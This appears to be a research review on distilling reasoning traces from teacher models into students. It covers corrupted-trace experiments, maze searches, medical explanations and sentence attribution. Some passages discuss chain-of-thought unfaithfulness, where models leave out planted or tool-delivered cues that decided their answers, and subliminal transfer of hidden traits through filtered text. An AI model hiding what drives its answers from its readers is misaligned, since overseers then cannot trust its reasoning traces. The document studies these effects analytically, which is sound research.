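R1 mentioned the planted hint in 39% of the traces where the hint had changed its answer. This rate isn't enough to calculate the share of unfaithful traces in an ordinary training set, which contains no planted hints. That share also depends on how often something in the prompt decides the answer. If this happened in 1% of traces and R1 failed to mention it 61% of the time, about 0.6% of all traces would leave out a deciding cue. If it happened in 20%, the figure would be about 12%. The hint test doesn't measure how often this happens, and neither figure includes traces that are unfaithful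 for other reasons, such as those where the model simply recalled the answer.

The 0.37% figure from Arcuschin and colleagues was measured without a planted cue, but it covers only yes-or-no comparisons and counts pairs of questions. A dataset would rarely include both questions in a pair. If it did, an answer filter would tend to remove the trace with the wrong answer and keep the other, along with whatever bias produced it. A reader who saw only the remaining trace would not see the contradiction between the two.

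Answer-conditioned traces are an exception, because the developer puts the answer in every prompt. Traces from agents may be another. An agent reads emails, notes and web pages as it works, and any of these can steer its answer. The models that Gema and colleagues tested were least likely to record a cue's influence when the cue came through a tool in raw material of this kind.

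## Do students need traces that are true?

A trace that leaves out a cause or gets a step wrong may still be good training material. Researchers have tested this by comparing students trained on deliberately damaged traces with students trained on intact ones. The damage ranges from a wrong final answer to a trace written for a different problem, and the results can look contradictory.

### Traces that end in the wrong answer

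In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 intact R1 traces for mathematics and coding problems. Its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 48.9% to 57.0% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Adjusting fewer than 5% of the student's parameters worked about as well as adjusting all of them, so they suspected that the student was learning a pattern of reasoning and not much new knowledge.

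To find out which features of a trace matter, they took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba. They damaged these traces in several ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. For the wrong-answer version, they used the same number of traces in which QwQ had reached a wrong answer. These are average scores over four mathematics benchmarks:

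| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

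The published table gives 56.7 for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2, which is also the figure in the text.

The student trained on traces with wrong answers averaged 3.2 points lower than the one trained on correct traces. That is about a quarter of the 12.1 points that correct traces had added. Most of the difference comes from AIME 2024, where the student trained on wrong answers solved three fewer of the 30 problems. That gap could easily be larger or smaller in another run.

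A larger test found an even smaller loss. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained students from the Qwen and Llama families on one set or the other. In mathematics, students trained only on traces with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on traces with right answers, and their gain was 94.7% as large.

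Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on traces that ended in wrong answers, then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, so it hadn't simply memorised the wrong answers. The version trained on right answers reached 36.4%. Wrong traces also helped when right ones were scarce. A smaller student averaged 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when five times as many wrong ones were added.

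The set of wrong traces probably also contains more attempts at hard problems, because a model makes more mistakes on those. Practice on hard problems may have offset some of the harm from the errors.

### How much of a wrong trace is wrong?

A trace with a wrong answer can still contain correct steps. If a model splits 17 × 24 into the right partial products and then adds 340 and 68 to get 418, its method is sound and only the final addition is wrong. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma 2 27B and judged that six had only minor problems. They also read ten traces with right answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed.

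One of the flawed traces counts the ways to choose four courses from six, when English is compulsory and at least one of the others must be algebra or geometry. There are three ways to take both mathematics courses, three to take only algebra and three to take only geometry, so the answer is nine. The trace also adds 3 + 3 + 3, but in the last two cases it picks one course from the remaining three when it should pick two. There are three ways to do either, so the errors don't affect the total. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this trace and throw away the six nearly sound ones.

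To see how students cope with worse damage, Chandra and colleagues had the Gemma teacher write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its correct-answer traces. These are the best scores that Gemma 2 2B reached on MATH-500 with each mixture:

| Share of completely flawed traces | Best score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
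| 100% | 8% |

The model scored 12% before any training, so training on the completely flawed traces made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces gave 19%, about the same as the mixture in which a quarter of the traces were flawed. Students can therefore learn from traces that include some falsehoods, but they learn less as the amount of falsehood increases.

How well students tolerate wrong traces depends on the task. On grade-school mathematics, Gemma 2 2B did slightly better after training on wrong answers (40%) than on right ones (38%). In the Countdown puzzle, where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, it scored 16% after training on wrong answers and 36% after training on right ones. The other two students showed a similar gap. A Countdown solution has only a few operations, and all of them have to fit together to hit the target, so a failed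 attempt is a less useful example. Chandra and colleagues also cite Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated errors in their training data but are sensitive to even a few that corrupt every later step.

Being correct isn't enough to make a trace good training data, either. Gemma 2 2B scored only 17% on MATH-500 after training on correct solutions written by people. Training on versions reworded by the larger Gemma model raised its score to 20%, and raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 30% to 37%. Chandra and colleagues attribute these gains to the reworded text being closer to what the student would write itself.

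### Random digits and misplaced steps

Li and colleagues found that the student still averaged 62.0% when they randomised 70% of the digits, even though this produces lines such as "1 + 1 = 3" and looks much more damaging than a wrong answer. When they randomised all the digits, the average fell to 2.7%.

A short calculation helps to explain the sudden collapse. Suppose each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one from 0 to 9. The random digit will match the original one time in ten, so the chance that the right digit appears is

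0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

while each of the nine wrong digits appears with a probability of 0.07. The SFT loss trains the student to match these probabilities, so it still learns that the right digit is about five times as likely as any other. If it picks the most probable digit each time, it will write the right one. When every digit is random, each has a probability of 0.1, and the student is trained to treat all digits as equally likely. The result at 70% therefore shows that students can see through a lot of random noise. It doesn't show that the numbers in a trace are unimportant.

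Li and colleagues also shuffled the steps in the traces, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other correct traces, leaving the final solution intact. They had another model divide each trace into steps at each change of direction or self-check. Shuffling all the steps removed nearly all the benefit of training, and the other two changes left the student worse than before training.

The students imitated the traces they were trained on. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems introduced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1", or proposed a different approach without having tried one. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used words like "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote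 nine times as much, but its accuracy didn't improve.

Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters and the content of its steps hardly does. Their subtitle is "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The claim about structure has good support, but their own results count against the claim about content. Shuffling and replacing steps both destroy their order. The main difference is that shuffled steps are still about the right problem, and the student trained on them scored 11.6 points higher. What the steps are about is part of their content, so content matters at least that much. The experiments show that students can tolerate errors within steps if the steps are relevant and in order.

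The structure that helped also has to include the search. Li and colleagues trained the student on short worked solutions from a public dataset, and it got worse on all four benchmarks, falling from 84.8% to 70.4% on MATH-500. This fits Xiang and colleagues' argument that polished solutions leave out what a student needs, although the short solutions also came from a different source.

### Traces for the wrong maze

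Mathematics traces are hard to check automatically, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes. Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 squares, some of them walls, and the model has to write a list of moves from the start to the goal. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of squares it could explore next, and gives each square n a score:

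f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start, and h(n) estimates the distance left as the number of rows plus columns between the square and the goal. A square five moves from the start, and three rows and four columns from the goal, scores 5 + (3 + 4) = 12. At each step A* takes the square with the lowest score, moves it to a closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it reaches the goal. The program writes a line for every square it opens or closes, and those lines form the trace.

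Because the rules are exact, a second program can strictly test whether a trace is valid by replaying it. The program rejects the trace if, for example, a step enters a wall or closes a square that was never on the open list.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only the solutions, and some saw each maze with its own A* trace. Others saw swapped traces, where every maze came with its own solution but with the trace for a different maze. One training set consisted of mazes without loops, and another had walls scattered at random. These are the percentages of mazes solved:

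| Training mazes | Traces | Same type of maze | Long corridors, no loops | Cave-like, with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 19.9 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 29.0 | 95.4 |

On the type of maze used in training, the models trained on swapped traces did slightly better than those trained on correct ones in one case and much better in the other. They also mostly did better on unfamiliar mazes. Yet none of the traces they wrote was valid. They typically wrote a search of a different maze, then gave the right path through the one in the question.

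Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a right answer. On familiar mazes, a valid trace came with 97.7% of the loop-free model's right answers and 81.1% of the random-wall model's. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, the share fell to about half.

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models with RL, rewarding right answers. The random-wall model trained on correct traces went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model also solved more mazes, and its traces stayed about as valid as before. The two models trained on swapped traces reached 98.5% and 99.5%, still with no valid traces. So rewarding answers doesn't necessarily make traces less valid, but the reward doesn't depend on their validity.

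Surprisingly, even irrelevant traces help. Swapped traces may still teach the model about mazes in general, such as which squares are next to each other. Writing the trace also gives the network many more passes before it starts its answer, and it could use them for computation that the text doesn't show.

The advantage of swapped traces over correct ones may have a different cause. A model trained on correct traces learns to take its answer from its trace, so it fails when the trace goes wrong, while a model that has learned to disregard its trace is less affected. Across the test mazes, 36% of the loop-free model's traces were malformed when it trained on correct traces, compared with 10% when it trained on swapped ones, and in many cases models kept writing until they ran out of space.

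Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when some traces were swapped but recovered when nearly all were. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. This fits the idea that a model has to learn either to use its trace or to ignore it, and does badly when the better option varies unpredictably.

### Pretrained models and mazes

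The maze models knew nothing before training, whereas the students in reasoning distillation have already learned from a huge amount of text. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, using 50,000 loop-free mazes and A* traces written out in English. These are the percentages solved:

| Training | Same type of maze | Long corridors, no loops | Cave-like, with loops |
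|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

They take these results as preliminary evidence that their findings extend to pretrained models, because the model solved only 1.3% of the familiar mazes before training and 98.0% after training on swapped traces. But it solved 99.7% after training on solutions alone, so the swapped traces added nothing there, and they lowered accuracy considerably on cave-like mazes. Correct traces raised accuracy on long-corridor mazes by 21 points over solutions alone. For the pretrained model, whether the traces were true clearly mattered on one type of unfamiliar maze, and the surprising benefit of irrelevant traces disappeared.

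Kambhampati and colleagues, from the same group, use the maze results to argue against calling traces reasoning. The models trained from scratch show that a trace can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean, but they are weak evidence of what happens when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained student.

### Wrong facts and right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested pretrained students on questions about short passages. In one example, a passage lists a man's jobs with their dates, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace names the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the sentence about the museum. For the incorrect version, a program chose a wrong relation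 and a wrong sentence but kept the right answer.

They used three sets of questions: CoTemp, on overlapping dates; MARCO, from real web searches; and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises. The students' accuracy was:

| Questions | Student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
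| CoTemp | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

On CoTemp, the two small students did best when trained with incorrect traces and worst with correct ones. Both did best with correct traces on MARCO and with no traces on bAbI. The 8B student did better on CoTemp with correct traces than with incorrect ones, but neither beat training without traces. Bhambri and colleagues describe the 8B result as consistent with the others. It fits their general point that correct traces don't guarantee better answers, but it suggests that the advantage of incorrect traces on CoTemp may be limited to small students.

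The small students may have done worse with correct traces for the same reason as the maze models. After training on correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation in only 47% of its own traces. If it learned to rely on that step, its errors there would have carried over into its answers.

The incorrect traces may not have been as damaging as intended. On CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B still picked the right sentence 57% of the time after training on traces that quoted wrong ones. On MARCO, both students picked the right passage more often after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. Either the scoring was lenient or the students learned less from the false steps than expected.

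Bhambri and colleagues also argue that the correctness of a student's trace has little to do with the correctness of its answer. Some of their figures for this can't be compared directly. They report that Llama 3.2 1B wrote a correct trace followed by a wrong answer for 94.8% of MARCO questions, but their accuracy table shows that it answered 33.7% correctly, so at most 66.3% of its answers could be wrong.

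They support the argument with a chi-square test, which checks whether two things occur together more or less often than chance would predict. For students trained on incorrect traces, the test gave values of 0.34 and 2.93, both below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. They conclude that the null hypothesis, that traces and answers are independent, "is correct". A non-significant result can't establish that, because it can also occur when a link exists but is weak, or when too few traces are correct to reveal it. If traces and answers were independent, a value of 2.93 or more would occur only about 9% of the time. They ran the test only on students trained on incorrect traces, where a link is least likely.

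### Traces that people find easy to follow

The most readable traces weren't the most useful for training students. Bhambri and colleagues collected R1 traces for CoTemp questions that R1 had answered correctly, and had GPT-4o-mini write a summary and an explanation of each. They trained students on the raw traces, the summaries, the explanations, or the two-step traces from their program. The raw R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and the program's traces gave the lowest. The R1 traces were also much longer, so the students may have benefited from the extra text rather than from anything specific to R1's reasoning.

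One hundred people then rated examples of the four kinds of trace on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw five examples of a single kind:

| Statement or question | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow every step without getting confused | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
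| The reasoning is consistent with the facts in the passage | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The study lists the third statement and one about missing steps under "faithfulness", though both are about the text. A reader can check whether a trace agrees with the passage, but not whether it reports the process that produced the answer. The ratings therefore measure readability and something close to validity.

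The answers to the second statement are a warning for the same reason. People felt they understood the model's conclusion best when they read two short sentences in a fixed format. The researchers wrote the program that produced that format, so it shows how they would solve the problem, regardless of what the student's network did.

### Why foreign steps ruin one kind of training and not another

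Qwen2.5-32B got worse when its traces consisted of steps from other problems, while the small maze models did well with traces for other mazes. The two experiments differ in what the damage left intact and in what the student knew beforehand:

| Damage | About the right problem? | Do the steps follow from one another? | Student | Compared with correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer, mathematics | Yes | Mostly | Pretrained | Slightly worse |
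| Shuffled steps, mathematics | Yes | No | Pretrained | Much worse |
| Steps from other problems, mathematics | No | No | Pretrained | Much worse, and below no training |
| Swapped trace, mazes | No | Yes | From scratch | Mostly as good or better |
| Swapped trace, mazes | No | Yes | Pretrained | Worse, especially on unfamiliar mazes |
| Wrong relation and sentence, CoTemp | In part | Fixed format | Pretrained | Better for small students, worse at 8B |

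A swapped maze trace is a complete, coherent search. In the mathematics experiment, each trace combined steps from different problems, so almost no step followed from the one before. A student trained on such text learns to jump between unrelated ideas, and then has to work from the disjointed reasoning it produces.

Qwen2.5-32B also had more ability to lose, because it was pretrained and could already solve more than half of the mathematics problems. Training on the patchwork traces disrupted that ability. The small maze models were trained from scratch and reached only 10% when trained on solutions alone, so almost any useful signal would improve their scores.

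These two differences probably don't explain everything. The model in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* was also trained from scratch on complete traces swapped between problems, but it fell far behind on longer arithmetic problems. The form of the answer may be part of the reason. A maze solution lists every move, so the model can work out the path while writing it. The answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number, and a model that can't compute it in one pass needs the trace to hold its intermediate results, which a trace for another problem can't do.

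To help separate these explanations, researchers could swap complete traces between competition problems and train a pretrained student on them. If the student did about as well as one trained without traces, the broken transitions probably caused the harm in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Traces and answers can come together late

Some mismatches between traces and answers may only mean that training stopped too early. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as finding the tallest of three people. The model had to write down each person's height, which it had learned during training, and then give the answer. Throughout training, they measured

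gap = share of right answers − share of right answers with a fully correct trace

The gap is the share of answers that are right but come with an incorrect trace. If 80% of answers are right but only 50% are right and have a correct trace, the gap is 30 points. It was near zero at first because the model could neither get the answers right nor write correct traces. It widened partway through training, as the model found shortcuts to the answer before it had learned to write the whole trace correctly, and closed late in training. On harder problems, the gap grew larger and took longer to close.

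Pengmei and colleagues call this gap unfaithfulness, but it measures whether right answers come with valid traces. A model could close the gap by learning to write correct steps alongside an answer it reached through a shortcut. They also disturbed the network's activations to look for the tokens that the answer depended on. For models that wrote traces, they found no clear pattern when the task was to compare or sort people, but they did find one when the model had to follow a chain of linked facts, such as from a person to an employer to the employer's city. Models that didn't write traces failed completely on that task when tested on new chains, which is further evidence that the steps helped produce the answer.

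These models were small and learned only artificial tasks, so their timing can't be applied directly to a fine-tuned student. Still, the results suggest caution about brief training runs such as those on CoTemp, where the students saw the data three times. More training doesn't always help, since in the maze experiments the random-wall model's traces became less valid as RL improved its answers.

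### What damage can reveal about the original trace

Even if students learn as well from false traces as from true ones, the original traces may still have been real reasoning. In the maze experiments, the small models did at least as well on familiar mazes when the A* traces were swapped. The original traces were still accurate records of what A* had done, because A* writes each line as it carries out the operation.

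A trace's usefulness to a student also doesn't show that it records how the teacher reached the answer. Replacing the steps in QwQ's traces ruined them as training material, which shows that the original steps were useful to the student, but not that QwQ used them. If QwQ had recalled an answer and then written out a valid solution, the text could have been exactly the same, and replacing its steps would then have done the same harm. In the CoTemp experiment, a program wrote both the correct and the incorrect traces from labels in the dataset, so there was no teacher's process to record.

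Damaging a trace before training changes only what the student sees, so it cannot show whether the teacher relied on a step. Testing that requires changing the step while the teacher is still working on the problem.

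## Do students learn the teacher's way of reasoning or only its style?

Experiments with damaged traces show which features of the text a student needs, but not what it learns from intact traces. The student might learn when to check a result and when to try another approach, or it might only copy the length of R1's text and its frequent use of "wait". To find out, researchers have compared students with their teachers, with similar models not trained on traces, and in one case with people.

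### Effort on easy and hard problems

People take longer over harder problems. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the length of a reasoning model's trace on a problem predicts how long people take over it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether this relationship holds after distillation. The first idiom in their title refers to someone who copied how people walked in Handan and forgot his own way of walking.

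They tested 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students distilled from R1, and six ordinary chat models from the same families and of the same sizes as the students. The six tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes. For each model, they calculated

r = correlation(log of tokens written, log of human response time)

| Models | Average correlation | Average accuracy |
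|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.640 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.558 | 95.9% |
| Six ordinary models | 0.534 | 85.7% |
| Six R1-distilled students | 0.341 | 90.0% |

The students reproduced R1's overall spread of trace lengths, but there is no sign that training on R1's traces made them more likely to write longer traces on the same problems as R1. Within each task, their trace lengths correlated with R1's at 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary models, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09).

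Hu and colleagues also report a "Linear Inflation Law". The students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per unit of accuracy as the ordinary models, which Hu and colleagues take to mean that students multiply their usual length by a fixed factor, however hard the problem. This can't explain the lower correlation. If C is the original length, then

log(2.44 × C) = log C + log 2.44

Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change a correlation, so students that did this would still have had a correlation of 0.534. The factor describes averages, and the correlation must have fallen because of changes that differ from problem to problem.

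The conclusion that human-like effort comes from RL and disappears under SFT also goes beyond the data. The comparison includes only one RL-trained reasoning teacher, and the difference between it and the students is barely significant (p = 0.044). DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, came fairly close to R1.

The gap between the students and the ordinary models has better statistical support (p = 0.011). But Hu and colleagues describe the ordinary models as the students before distillation, which isn't always correct. DeepSeek made the 7B student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas the comparison uses the Instruct version, which had further training. So the 7B student may not have had the higher correlation even before distillation.

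Trace length is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. R1 wrote long traces for recall questions even when a probe could read its answer from the start. A small student that had learned to write more when stuck might also get stuck on different problems than R1 or people do. This is probably not the whole explanation, since ordinary models of the same sizes tracked human response times better.

The students were more accurate too, especially on syllogisms, where they averaged 96.4% against 83.9% for the ordinary models. Longer text gives a network more forward passes, so a student can benefit from it even while distributing its effort badly. The study is decent evidence that these students didn't learn from R1 where more effort is needed, but weak evidence that they learned only style.

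### Better answers with worse steps

A student can also copy the form of an expert explanation without the knowledge to fill it in. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, found this in medicine. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 explanations that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for questions from a US medical licensing exam. They used another model, Kimi-K2.6, to check each step of the student's reasoning for factual errors. Two clinicians independently checked a sample of 450 steps without knowing which model had written them.

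| Measure | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of 64 answers is right | 74.7% | 84.1% | Not reported |
| Steps with a factual error, Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with a factual error, first clinician | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps with a factual error, second clinician | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

For the average question, the error rate rose by 16.1 percentage points. In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after training, but after training it confused a kidney's impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. On the 784 questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of steps with errors also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, so keeping only traces with right answers wouldn't solve the problem.

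The answers improved mainly because the student chose better among options it already gave before training. Training turned the majority answer from wrong to right on 159 questions, and on 123 of them the right option had already been the student's second most common answer. Choosing among these options takes much less medical knowledge than writing a correct explanation.

The error rate rose most in steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis, from 31.1% to 61.8%. In these steps, a student can easily imitate an expert's wording but needs a lot of knowledge to get the content right. Words that express caution, such as "may", were about as common as before, so a reader would get no warning that the explanations had become less reliable.

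Some of the harm came from how the researchers collected the traces. For 4.3% of them, the teacher had seen the right answer and reasoned towards it, which Lee and colleagues found harmful in mathematics. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without those traces, the increase on a 500-question subset fell from 16.0 points to 11.8.

The pattern varied by student and task. Larger students had smaller increases. Mistral-7B started with much less medical knowledge, and its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6% while its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-8B's steps got no worse. The teacher ran with its thinking mode off, so the results concern ordinary explanations, not the long traces that reasoning models write.

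Jiang and colleagues made the student answer at successive points in its reasoning, and after training it settled on its answer slightly later than before. Its confidence before any reasoning also fell, from 0.75 to 0.64. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the student had started adding explanations to answers it had already chosen. If anything, its answers could have depended more on the reasoning text after training, even though that text contained more errors, but the study didn't test whether they did.

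### Tracing a sentence to the teacher

Some of what students write seems to come from their teachers. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave distilled models new problems to solve. They then compared how probable each sentence of the solutions was under the distilled model, the teacher, and the student as it was before distillation.

A sentence's probability here is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, which keeps long sentences from scoring low just because they are long. A sentence with two tokens whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

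Suppose a distilled student working on 17 × 24 writes "Let me check this with 17 × 25 − 17." Depending on the scores, the sentence could fall into any of four classes. These scores are invented:

| Original student | Teacher | Distilled student | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | Shared: all three are about equal |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Teacher: much more probable under the teacher than under the original student |
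| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Student: much more probable under the original student than under the teacher |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Boosted: about equal under those two, but different after distillation |

A sentence counts as shared if no two scores differ by more than 0.1. The class of each remaining sentence depends on whether the teacher's score and the original student's differ by more than a second threshold, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.2.

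Liu and colleagues applied this to the R1-distilled 7B model, an 8B student of R1-0528, and LIMO-v2, a 32B model trained on only 800 examples. They used problems from AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the models analysed the question and planned what to do.

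A boosted sentence was about as probable under the original student as under the teacher, so training strengthened something the student could already write. The 70% is therefore not the share that the students took from their teachers. The solutions also came from the distilled models, which tend to write sentences to which they assign high probability. This selection would put some sentences in the boosted class even if training had changed the probabilities at random.

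The teacher class is better evidence of transfer. To check it, Liu and colleagues took a student trained on R1's traces and repeated the analysis with gpt-oss-120b as the supposed teacher. The share of teacher sentences fell and the share of student sentences rose, so the match was specific to R1 rather than something any strong reasoning model would produce.

In mathematics, the teacher sentences were mainly explicit calculations, followed by checks of the calculations and of the solution's logic. If the students had learned only R1's verbal habits, these sentences would probably have been mostly phrases such as "wait" and "let me think". Many of the reflections and changes of direction were in the boosted class, which suggests that the students could already produce them and training made them more frequent.

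Teacher sentences were more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers from the 7B and 8B models, but more common in right answers in the later parts of solutions from LIMO-v2, a larger model. Strengthening a student's existing tendencies may help large models and hurt small ones, although LIMO-v2 also differs from the other two models in its training data.

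The link between teacher sentences and right answers partly follows from the method. A strong model usually gives a correct calculation a higher probability than a weak one, so a correct line is more likely to count as a teacher sentence, wherever the student learned it. The original student's limits can also contribute to the link. Qwen2.5-Math-7B works well only up to about 4,000 tokens, and beyond that point the text from its distilled version quickly became mostly teacher sentences. Continuing past that limit is a real gain, but the student could do this without learning how R1 solves problems.

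To test whether teacher sentences cause better performance, Liu and colleagues used them to choose training data. For each question, they picked the R1 trace with the most teacher sentences, meaning those to which R1 assigned a much higher probability than the untrained student did. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 58.7% on four mathematics benchmarks after training on these traces, compared with 56.2% after training on randomly chosen ones. But picking the longest trace for each question gave 57.9%, so most of the gain may have come from length.

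### Attention to the same sentences

Attention heads are the parts of a network that draw on earlier text, and some of them concentrate on the influential sentences that Bogdan and colleagues call thought anchors. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) used such heads to test whether a student, Llama 3.2 3B, comes to focus on the same sentences as its teacher, the R1-distilled 7B model.

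Both models read 128 of the teacher's traces. For each model, Hartman and colleagues ranked the sentences by how much attention they received from these heads. They compared the full rankings, and also calculated the overlap between the two sets of top five sentences, meaning the number of shared sentences divided by the number of different sentences in the two sets combined:

| Measure | MATH, before training | MATH, after training | MMLU, before training | MMLU, after training |
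|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap between the top fives | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

An overlap of 0.33 corresponds to about 2.5 shared sentences out of five, and 0.41 to about 2.9. The student therefore gained less than half a shared sentence on MATH, and about the same on MMLU. Most of the overlap existed before the student saw any of the teacher's traces, probably because some sentences receive attention from any model that can read them.

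Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors, but they also call the experiment a first sanity check, which is a fairer description. There was no control student trained on another model's traces, so the increase could come from practice at reading long mathematical text. The models were also reading the same traces, so the result doesn't show that the student relies on similar sentences when it writes its own. The teacher was itself a student of R1, so the comparison is a further step from the original reasoning.

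### Finishing a half-written solution

A student that can imitate only the style of a solution should struggle to finish one it did not start. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Imitation* with 1,000 correct solutions. They gave students the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each solution and sampled four continuations from each point. A student's recovery score is the share of the 12 continuations per solution that reached the right answer.

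The researchers chose half of the solutions because a small model often solved the problem, and half because it seldom did:

| Student | All solutions | Often solved | Seldom solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5% | 98.4% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

For the 0.6B student, the gap between the two halves was 65.7 points after it saw a quarter of the solution and 23.4 points after it saw three quarters. The extra text evidently helped it with problems it could rarely solve otherwise. It probably had to use the information in the text to benefit, though three quarters of a solution may leave very little to work out.

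Although the paper's subtitle is *Auditing the Recoverability of Reasoning in Distilled Models*, its test measures whether a student can use a trace before training on it, not what the student learned from distillation. Running the test on the same student before and after training would come closer to showing what it learned. Ideally, the comparison would include a control in which the student sees none of the solution, because a student that can solve a problem alone doesn't need the teacher's steps.

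Li and colleagues also compared ordinary training on the text with training that used both the text and the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Adding the probabilities raised accuracy by 15.8 points for solutions the student had trouble continuing and by 8.8 points for the others. Because the probabilities include alternatives that the text leaves out, this result supports Xu and colleagues' view that a trace omits something useful. It also suggests that small students would gain the most from the missing information.

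### Traits that don't appear in the text

Text can also pass on traits of a teacher that nobody could find by reading it. Cloud and others reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe and extend the result in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. A teacher with some trait, such as a liking for owls, writes text unrelated to the trait, and a filter removes any sign of it. A student trained on the text still picks up the trait. Cloud and others mostly used number sequences, but they also found the effect with code and reasoning traces.

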